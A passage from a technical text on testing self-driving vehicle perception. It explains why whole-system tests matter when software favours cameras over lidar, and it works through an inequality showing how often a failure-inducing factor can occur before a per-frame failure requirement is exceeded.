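The vehicle must also act on the correct sensor reading. Madala and Do describe a vehicle whose software prioritizes its cameras over its lidar. The lidar detects a pedestrian but the cameras do not, so the vehicle does not respond to her. A test of the sensors alone would count her as detected, so the evidence has to come from tests of the complete system.

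### Tests of factors outside the list

Once someone suspects a factor, a developer can test it directly by editing images, fitting different windshields or parking a car with flashing lights on a test track. The test measures how much the factor raises the failure rate, and a random sample of real driving shows how often the factor occurs. Together, these two measurements give a limit that engineers can monitor.

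In the example with two districts, suppose the requirement is at most 1 failure in 1,000 frames. The network fails on 1 in 10,000 frames without the factor and on half of those with it. If *s* is the share of frames that contain the factor, the requirement holds as long as

$$0.0001\,(1-s) + 0.5\,s \le 0.001$$

which means that *s* can be at most about 0.18%. The first district, at 0.1%, is acceptable, and the second, at 1%, is not. Before expanding the service, the developer could label a few thousand random frames from the second district and discover the problem without waiting for a collision. It could then retrain the network on frames with the factor, add a sensor that the factor doesn't affect, or keep the vehicle out of that district.
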